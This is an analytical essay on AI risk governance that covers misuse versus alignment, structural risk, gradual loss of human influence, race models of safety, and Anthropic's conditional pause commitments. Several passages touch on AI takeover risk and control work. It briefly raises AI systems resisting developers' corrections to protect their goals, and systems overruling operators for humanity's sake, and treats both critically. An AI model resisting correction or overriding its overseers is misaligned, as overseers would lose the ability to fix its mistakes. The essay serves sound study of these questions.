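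Whether alignment techniques favour the misuser is less clear, because developers also use them to teach models to refuse requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers by comparing them, and they may prefer more helpful answers or less dangerous ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without training in helpfulness would be much less dangerous to begin with, and that a little extra training can remove the refusals. Whoever runs a model may also be able to leave its safeguards off, as AISI did in its hacking tests.

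The strength of this reply depends on which models are compared. Almost any useful model is easier to misuse than one too erratic to use, but no company is going to sell the erratic one. Companies choose between a helpful model that refuses some requests and one that refuses none, and in that comparison more work on refusals makes misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly acknowledge this. They say the trade-off depends on the technique, and they recommend research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, without giving anyone finer control over what it does.

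Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also say that alignment may be worth it even where it raises the risk of misuse. Suppose it cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and don't overlap, the total risk falls from 22% to 15%. If misuse had risen to 20% instead, the total would be 25% and alignment would have made things worse. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these risks, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour measures that plausibly reduce both, such as outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability and less racing between developers. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets independent researchers study the model and stops a few companies from monopolising it, but also gives every misuser the same access as its developer.

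The trade-off seems hardest to avoid when people want to be able to correct a system. If its developers can change its goals after discovering a mistake, a thief or a new government with the same access can change them too. A system that protected its goals would resist the thief, but it would also resist developers trying to correct a mistake in those goals.

### Aligning systems with everyone

One reply is that alignment should not aim at obedience to the operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that if a system is aligned with every being whose interests count morally, its users could not get its full cooperation in harming any of them. Such a system would refuse to help with a coup. Aligning systems this way is close to what Korinek calls social alignment, and it would turn part of the governance problem into an engineering problem.

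But someone still has to choose the target. Großmann argues that alignment isn't well defined, that where people can define it they can't solve it in general, and that solving it wouldn't be enough to prevent serious harm. He bases the first claim on the argument that people's values conflict and change, so they don't determine a single target. An old example from voting theory illustrates the conflict. Ann prefers policy X to Y and Y to Z, Ben prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and Carla prefers Z to X and X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever policy the system chooses, a majority would have preferred a different one.

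Gabriel and Keeling, whom Großmann discusses, suggest aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which doesn't require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but thinks it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. He is right, but this may be an improvement, because people who disagree about values often accept a procedure, such as an election or a court. They accept it partly because they can appeal or vote again, so the principles would have to stay open to revision, and whoever could revise them would be in a strong position.

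A target based on what people want has a further weakness. Großmann points out that AI systems can change people's values by interacting with them, and so change the standard by which people later judge the systems. A government with persuasive enough AI might be able to change its citizens' wishes instead of acting against them.

Owners may not want a public-spirited system. Customers pay for help with their own aims, and an owner with access to the weights may be able to retrain a system that keeps objecting. A system that overrules its operator for humanity's sake is also partly beyond the operator's control, and sometimes the operator will be right about what humanity needs.

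Großmann's second claim matters less here because the starting assumption is that engineers have solved alignment. But if their solution is only nearly perfect, even a rare failure can spread when systems copy themselves or each other's behaviour.

### Harm with no culprit

Some historians think that railways helped cause the First World War. Timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little time for diplomacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this disputed example to show how a technology can contribute to a catastrophe while working as intended. They compare the structural perspective to asking what made a slope so steep, rather than what set off the avalanche.

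AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. Countries deter a nuclear attack by making sure enough of their weapons would survive it to strike back, for example by keeping some on submarines that are hard to find. If AI made these submarines much easier to track, a country that feared losing them might escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The AI systems would have worked as intended by finding submarines, and any war that followed might not involve AI.

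People's circumstances can in turn affect the risks of AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but a better one would not have removed the pressures that led engineers to switch off the car's emergency brake. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for that brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had worried that sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

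Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three categories of risk, accident, misuse and structure, can overlap, though it is easy to read them as separate. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explains that structure is mainly a way of looking at a risk, so an accident or a misuse can also have structural causes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how far better incentives would reduce a particular risk.

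A reader of the post objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers had chosen to put appearances ahead of safety. Another commenter recommended a legal scale that runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to genuine accidents. The scale is useful because bad incentives explain a decision without excusing it. Switching off the brake seems more like recklessness than an accident, and "no single actor at fault" fits the railways better than Uber.

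### Ten firms and a human reviewer

The same logic applies to ten trading firms whose AI systems buy and sell exactly as instructed. Each firm has a person who reviews large trades. Removing this review lets a firm trade faster, which is worth 3 to it. But faster trading also makes the whole market more likely to crash, which costs each of the ten firms 1, including the firm that removed its review. The table shows what one firm ends up with.

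| Other firms that remove review | If this firm keeps review | If this firm removes review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Removing review leaves a firm 2 better off whatever the others do, so every firm removes it. All ten end up at −7, when they could have stayed at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Each removal gives one firm 3 but causes losses of 10 across the group, a net loss of 7, so ten removals leave the group down 70. From the fourth removal on, even the firms that have removed review are worse off than when they started, but none can improve its position by restoring review alone. A firm that did so after all ten had removed it would go from −7 to −9.

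An agreement can be worthwhile even if only some of the firms join. If four of them restore review together, each gives up 3 and saves 4, so it rises from −7 to −6. The other six give up nothing and rise from −7 to −3. Each of the four would therefore rather be one of the six, which is why such agreements are hard to form and sustain.

Better alignment doesn't change the payoffs unless it makes crashes less likely. In general, if removing review is worth *g* to a firm and costs each of the ten firms *c*, the trap exists when *g* is between *c* and 10*c*. Systems that caused fewer crashes would lower *c*, and if *c* fell below 0.3, removing review would benefit the group. But more trustworthy systems make a human reviewer seem less necessary, which could raise *g* without lowering *c*. The example also leaves out other people a crash would hurt, such as pensioners whose savings are in the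 market.

### Whether aligned systems add up to an aligned society

Großmann's third claim is that alignment isn't sufficient, because it doesn't "compose". Each system can be aligned while the group isn't, and an aligned group may still do harm when it deals with people and institutions. He is arguing against the idea that AI development could safely resume once alignment is solved, and cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop until then. Someone could make that demand without believing that solving alignment would be enough, but the demand does make alignment sound like the last obstacle.

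Großmann's experimental evidence for the claim is weaker than it looks. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, and find that pressure to conform can drive a whole population towards the opposite opinion. But an agent that gives in to this pressure is no longer aligned by their definition. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, which is a control failure if their developer wanted them to keep the shared one. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

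Shen and colleagues tested models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, both alone and in organisations of several agents. The organisations were better than single agents at achieving business goals but worse by the constitution's ethical standards. A developer could reply that the training was incomplete and that training agents in groups would fix the problem. Even so, the result is a good reason to test agents in groups as well as individually.

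The trading firms are a clearer example, because no system fails its operator. But the example depends on each system serving a single firm. If all ten served the whole group, each would weigh a gain of 3 against a loss of 10 and keep the reviewer. So aligning each system with its own operator isn't enough to produce a good result for everyone, but aligning them all with a common aim might be.

A common aim would still not be enough if the systems misjudged their combined effect. Großmann notes that many institutions depend on the effort it takes to use them. Writing a detailed objection to a planning decision used to take an evening, so an office might receive 50. If everyone has an assistant that can write one in seconds, the office might receive 50,000 and be unable to read them all. No single letter does noticeable harm, so even an assistant that cares about the public might send one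 unless it considers what the other assistants are doing.

Feedback can mislead systems with good aims in another way. Großmann describes work by Ensign and colleagues on software that predicts where crime will occur. In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, and the police go each day to the one with more recorded crime. If chance puts one district ahead on the first day, the police go there, record more crime and keep going back. The other district's record never grows because nobody is there to add to it. The police end up ignoring that district, even though each record is accurate and everyone wants to reduce crime.

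Großmann is therefore right that alignment isn't sufficient, but his wider claim that it doesn't compose needs qualifying. Most of the clear cases involve systems that serve different people, and the rest involve systems that don't know enough about each other or the effects of their actions. More knowledge and better communication might help with the second kind of failure, but the trading firms could understand their situation perfectly and still end up at −7.

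### Losing influence without disobedience

Kulveit and colleagues think that the same kind of pressure could gradually remove people's influence over society. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the economy's output goes to paying for labour. If AI does most of the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

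Governments might change in a similar way. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be too. Politicians could try to protect people by taxing these companies and sharing out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving an economic problem makes a political one worse.

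All of this can happen even if every system obeys. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and governments fear falling behind their rivals if they hold back. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't sufficient, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence.

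It might also be pleasant for a long time. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while consumers' share of all spending falls from 70% to 14%. They are still twice as rich, because they now spend 140 instead of 70. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI spreads, then collapse before it has taken over every task. Workers who relied on wages as a warning sign would see no problem for years, until it was too late. In the paper's worst case, AI outbids people for land and energy, and even basic necessities become unaffordable.

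The strength of this argument depends on how much people's influence rests on being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so neither example shows what would happen if hardly anyone were needed.

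Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the story of gradual decline is unlikely because the people in it hardly react. He objects that all its feedback reinforces the decline and that it leaves out organised opposition. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. In the same way, the prospect of very advanced AI could cause sudden political change before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in social development a "social singularity".

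Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose their influence gradually without resisting, but he overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues ignore this. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether the state, the economy and culture could keep each other in check. They answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that states can use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But they don't show how strong these effects are compared with the resistance. Jedlička doesn't measure the resistance either, and he expects serious conflict, which could as easily leave people worse off as restore their influence.

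Obedient and capable AI might also help people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other measures, AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with automated business, as well as better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. In the example of the ten trading firms, delegates might quickly draft a contract under which any firm that removes its review pays 3 into a common fund. A firm that removed review alone would then get 3 − 1 − 3, or −1, so it would do better to keep its reviewer. If the firms had failed to agree only because negotiating was slow and complicated, this could solve the problem.

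The contract wouldn't solve the problem if a firm could sign it, secretly remove its review and keep the 2 it gains, and an obedient delegate would help its firm do this. Someone would have to detect the breach and collect the payment. Bargaining power would also remain unequal, since a rich firm or country could afford better delegates than a poor one. And easier negotiation helps people cooperate for any purpose, so the firms that agreed to keep their reviewers could use the same delegates to agree to charge their customers higher fees.

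## How competition reduces the safety a developer can afford

Safety controls can put an AI developer at a disadvantage, just as a trading firm that has a human review its trades is slower than one that doesn't. Controls on a new model take time to build and test, and they can make the finished model slower or less useful. A developer with no rivals can accept almost any of these drawbacks, but in a race, a few months of extra testing may let a rival take the lead. How much safety work a developer can do therefore depends on its competitors as well as its engineers.

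### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

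The winner's safety level equals its chance of success. A winner with *s* = 0.75 has a 75% chance of building an AI that works and a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

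The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart in capability, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by taking a little more risk.

### Solving the model

The easiest case to solve is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would succeed. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

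If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of an equally safe rival gains it *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now less safe by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

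With two teams, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety level of *s* = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Full precautions wouldn't last, because a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 56% and its payoff to about 0.508. The other team has the same incentive. The cuts end at 0.75 because the teams also fear a disaster. If only one team went down to 0.5, its chance of winning would rise to 65%, but its payoff would fall to about 0.33.

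If enmity is only 0.5, *en* is 1, which is less than μ. Both teams then take full precautions and the risk is zero.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the second version, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. It wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1). Stronger teams can maintain more safety, so *s* now rises with *x*, at a rate *s*′. A rival's score rises by 1 − *s*′ for each extra point of capability, so a team that cuts safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − *s*′) stronger. Balancing gain against loss as before gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), whose solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1. If μ is at most *en* − *e* + 1, the overall risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

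With the same two teams and *e* = 1, this means *s* = *x*/2. The stronger team's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Even a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the same level that every team chose when they knew nothing.

In the third version, all teams know each other's capabilities, and only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To win, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ, which gives it a chance of success just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader has to keep its safety low enough that the second team does better by letting it win, and the two options are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of 0.5 if it is half a point ahead and *e* = 1, but has to give up all safety if the two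 teams are equally capable.

The average risk over all possible gaps is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*. If μ is above *e*, the formula has an added term, (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*), because safety cannot go above 1. The table shows the risk for two teams and μ = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
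| Only its own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | about 52% | about 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Teams that know nothing all act like the average team. The model doesn't let teams use what they learn to reach an agreement, as real rivals might, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

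### Technical and political levers

When teams know nothing, safety depends only on μ/(*en*), so doubling μ has the same effect as halving either the enmity or the number of teams. Raising μ is a technical change. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, though people could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. The other two changes are political. Rivals can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and can reduce their number by merging.

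Adding teams can greatly increase the risk of disaster. At μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25% to 70% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

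The model so far takes the difficulty of control as given. Every team can achieve complete safety by making a fixed sacrifice, and a team that does so cannot fail. Two small changes, neither in the original paper, add technical progress to the model.

Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of 1. Cutting safety helps a team less when *k* is small, and the equilibrium without information becomes *s* = μ/(*ken*). In the example with *e* = 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.75 is enough to make both teams take full precautions, so lowering enmity as well would add no safety. Lowering *k* and lowering enmity are substitutes here, in the sense Dafoe used.

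Suppose instead that even the best methods work only with probability *q*. This shrinks every payoff in the same proportion, so the teams choose the same *s* as before, but the risk of disaster becomes 1 − *qs*.

| Chance *q* that the best methods work | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

Calming the rivalry reduces risk by 15 percentage points when *q* is 60% and by 20 points when it is 80%, so more reliable methods and calmer rivalry are complements. Whether control and governance are substitutes or complements depends partly on whether researchers make known methods cheaper or find methods that work better. The first row of the table also shows the limit of coordination alone, since teams that stop racing still face a 40% risk because nobody knows a more reliable method.

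### How long the lead has to be

Bostrom's example of six months of control work generalises to a simpler condition that doesn't depend on an equilibrium. A developer can finish *d* months of safety work before anyone overtakes it only if its lead is longer than *d* months.

Only work that has to wait for the finished system counts towards *d*. Bostrom worried that part of the control mechanism might depend on the details of the system and so be impossible to build in advance. Any part that engineers can prepare beforehand shortens *d*, so the developer needs less of a lead.

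How long a developer can pause for safety work without being overtaken depends on its lead over the nearest rival that won't do the same work. If the second-placed developer also stops for six months, the leader keeps its lead over that rival. But a large field will probably include a developer that carries on. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of skipping the work, the chance that at least one skips it is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

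Controls can also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of the best systems doubles every six months. A safe system that runs at half speed is then six months behind an unsafe one. A hundredfold handicap is between six and seven doublings, or about 40 months, and few developers would have a lead that long. The handicap may be temporary, though. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner with a long enough lead could accept it while researchers look for better controls, or while it secures enough global coordination to prevent the launch of faster, less safe systems.

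In his 2017 slides, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer might be ahead by a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and not at all if they share everything. He put a question mark after the first two figures. Six months of control work would fit within a lead of a couple of years, but probably not within a lead of a few months.

A company's real lead over its competitors is hard to measure. One can count how long a new model stays at the top of a public ranking, or how long an open model, whose weights anyone can download, takes to match its score. Both methods compare release dates, which may be months later than the dates on which the models were finished. Suppose company A releases a model in January and company B matches it in April. A appears to be three months ahead. But if A finished its model in September and spent four months testing it,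 while B released its own on the day it was ready, A was seven months ahead. If A rushed its model out in January and B had been holding back a finished one since December, B was ahead.

Companies do hold models back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. During such a pause, Anthropic would fall behind in a ranking of released models even if its research continued at full speed.

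Scores can also make a follower look closer than it is. Copying an existing result may be easier than producing the next one, and a follower that matches today's model may not have the chips or staff to build its successor. But stealing the leader's weights could erase much of a long lead overnight. To know whether it has six months to spare, a developer therefore has to estimate what its rivals are keeping secret.

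### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic has written something close to the lead condition into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

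Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic's current test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

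| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of the same kind | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
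| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to delay when it has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. In Bostrom's analysis that is the most dangerous situation, and it is also where a pause by a single company would achieve least. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

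Even the commitment for a company in the lead may not allow enough time for the control work. Suppose the work takes six months and Anthropic is eight months ahead. If it considers a lead under three months insignificant, it can stop for only five months and has to resume with the work unfinished. To finish, it needs a lead that exceeds *d* by the margin it considers significant, which the policy doesn't specify. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

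A pause that ends too early could make the race tighter. The developers would be nearly level by then, and in the public-information version of the 2013 model, a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions without losing it. This is not an argument against pausing, since the unfinished work would still be further along than if Anthropic had never stopped. But ending a six-month pause after three months may bring much less than half the benefit.

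The change was controversial. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the earlier text said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post replied that if the commitment had been conditional all along, the policy could have said so directly, and called going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

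The commenter is right about the size of the change. Reserving the right to revise a promise is different from building a condition into it, because a company that revises has to do so publicly and explain itself. But an unconditional promise that a company would abandon under pressure doesn't give rivals much to rely on either. The second commitment in the table may be more useful to them, since under it a careful rival can expect Anthropic to match its care. In a stag hunt, that could be enough to keep both of them careful. But the commitment requires good evidence about *every* relevant competitor, so one holdout or one secretive competitor releases Anthropic from it.

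Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps the wording about a significant lead and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The pause in November shows that it was willing to hold models back. However, it paused general release, which a developer can do without losing any of its technical lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still regards stopping or pausing development as neither feasible nor desirable, though he wants to slow it down.

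### Openness, secrecy and power

Bostrom's paper on openness implies that secrecy may improve safety if developers need a lead over their rivals to have time to work on control. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Openness also speeds up progress, which leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up the rest of AI research more than theirs.

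But he distinguishes between kinds of openness. Developers who publish their safety methods and goals probably help everyone. Giving outsiders access may help too, because a team gets less objective feedback on its system's safety than on the system's abilities, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Openness about capabilities is harder to judge. It gives the public and governments time to adapt, but the 2013 model suggests that it can make the race worse.

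Developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to benefit even when they lose the race, which in the 2013 model means a lower *e*. A developer could promise rivals a share of its earnings while keeping its algorithms secret to protect its lead. The promise only helps if rivals believe it, and secrecy makes it harder to believe.

A long lead concentrates power. A developer that is two years ahead and needs six months for control has eighteen more months in which nobody can match it. Those months do nothing for control, but they could help a small group seize power or let a company monopolise the benefits. The best lead would be only slightly longer than *d*, the time needed for control.

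Nobody knows *d* in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A lead of 7 months is then enough half the time, 13 months is enough three-quarters of the time, and only a lead of more than 24 months is always enough. Extending the lead from 7 months to 13 and from 13 to 25 each raises the chance that it is enough by 25 percentage points, but the second extension adds twice as many months of unrivalled power. Someone who worries mainly about control would accept both extensions, while someone who worries more about tyranny might stop at 7 months.

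Openness does not always spread power, either. If computing power is scarce, open algorithms give most influence to the companies and states that can afford chips, roughly in proportion to their existing wealth. If an idea is missing, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a model in which an AI requires several key ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea, so a group of ten has a 65% chance. When only one idea is missing, the group is about 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. When three are missing and nobody shares, it is about 275 times as likely. If openness leaves everyone in the field waiting for one last idea, a lone researcher has a real chance of finding it, and if enough computing power is already available, that could give a very small group control of the future.

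Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, defended openness by arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can have an overwhelming advantage. Bostrom doubts that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same open code could also share a flaw, which would make them fail together. He accepts that a strong state might keep such systems in order, as it does companies, but he isn't sure how long the balance would last without one.

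In 2017, Bostrom favoured openness for the time being and recommended collaboration for later. While advanced AI is far off, a lead is of little use for control, and sharing brings ordinary benefits. But a field that has shared everything for years may find it hard to stop when a lead begins to matter, because researchers get used to openness and developers may make commitments to it that they can't easily withdraw.

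Several developers or governments could also hold a lead together. A joint project reduces the number of competitors, and if no partner can direct the system alone, it need not concentrate power as much as a company with the same lead would. It still puts the most powerful system in one place, so much depends on whether the partners can hold each other to their commitments after they have won the race.

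Amodei's proposals show how these aims can conflict. He wants democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The controls might lengthen American developers' lead and so give them room to slow down, but they don't widen the gaps among American developers. He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which corresponds to a high level of enmity, *e*, in the 2013 model. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety in that model is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of its lead. If a policy doubled the lead but also doubled the enmity, say from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader would be no more careful than before.

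### Does the winner take all?

In the 2013 model, only the first AI matters. If it fails there is a disaster, and if it works the race is over. So far AI has not developed like that. Amodei refers to a sizable number of actors who can build powerful AI, and Anthropic's policy is based on the idea that the risk depends on several developers at once.

Without a single winner, developers have less reason to rush. One that comes second can still find customers, so *e* is lower. But more systems can fail. If five developers each release a system with a 95% chance of being safe, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. The total risk might therefore be higher than in a winner-takes-all race, even if each developer is more careful.

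Developers may also expect a lead to become more valuable once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its systems double the speed of its research. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. But if the leader then stops, the rival still catches up in three months. This acceleration would strengthen the motive to race without giving the leader more time for control, unless AI also sped up the control work.

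### Does safety always cost speed?

The best evidence that safety measures set developers back commercially comes from the developers themselves, who have an interest in how it looks. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi goes through the examples Amodei gave to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which include delaying the Mythos model, filtering questions about biology very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Calvin lists counterexamples: $500 billion of computing deals, heavy internal spending on faster AI research and version 3 of the scaling policy.

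Most of these examples cost the developer money, whereas the race models are about time. A biology filter loses customers without slowing the research team. A delayed release postpones revenue, which may mean fewer chips next year, but the company can use the model internally in the meantime. The race models fit best when safety work stops training, or takes researchers and chips away from making the next model more capable. Outsiders can rarely see how long those delays are, and none of the examples comes with an estimate in months.

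There is also evidence that some precautions help a developer compete. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. If this is right, better recruitment and sales offset part of the cost of safety. But this works only for precautions that recruits or customers can see and care about, and Amodei is describing his own company's strategy.

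He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore leads others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. Whether the safer practices justify the added speed depends on how safe the best practices are. In the extended 2013 model, persuading every team to adopt the best known methods raises *s* to 1, but the risk is still 1 − *q*. The added speed might be justified if *q* is 95%, but if *q* is 50%, rivals who copy Anthropic perfectly still face an even chance of disaster, and perhaps face it sooner.

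Carelessness can also slow a developer down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, so its earlier savings on oversight led to delay. Suppose a precaution takes one month, and skipping it brings a 20% chance of an incident that stops work for six. Skipping it then causes an average delay of 1.2 months, so taking the precaution is faster on average. But a developer that is two weeks behind near the end of a race may still skip it. If its rival takes the precaution, the trailing developer will lose by taking it too, but has an 80% chance of winning by skipping it.

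Competition's effect on safety also depends on who pays for failures. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI makes work cheap to produce, while checking it still takes scarce human time, so firms have a private reason to use unverified AI output. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task is worth 10 if the AI does it correctly, which happens nine times in ten. An undetected mistake does 50 of damage, of which the firm bears 10. Checking costs 3 and catches every mistake. It saves the firm an average of only 1 per task in damage, so the firm has a reason to skip it, even though checking would prevent an average of 5 in total damage.

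| | Value to the firm | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking | 8 | 4 |
| With checking | 6 | 6 |

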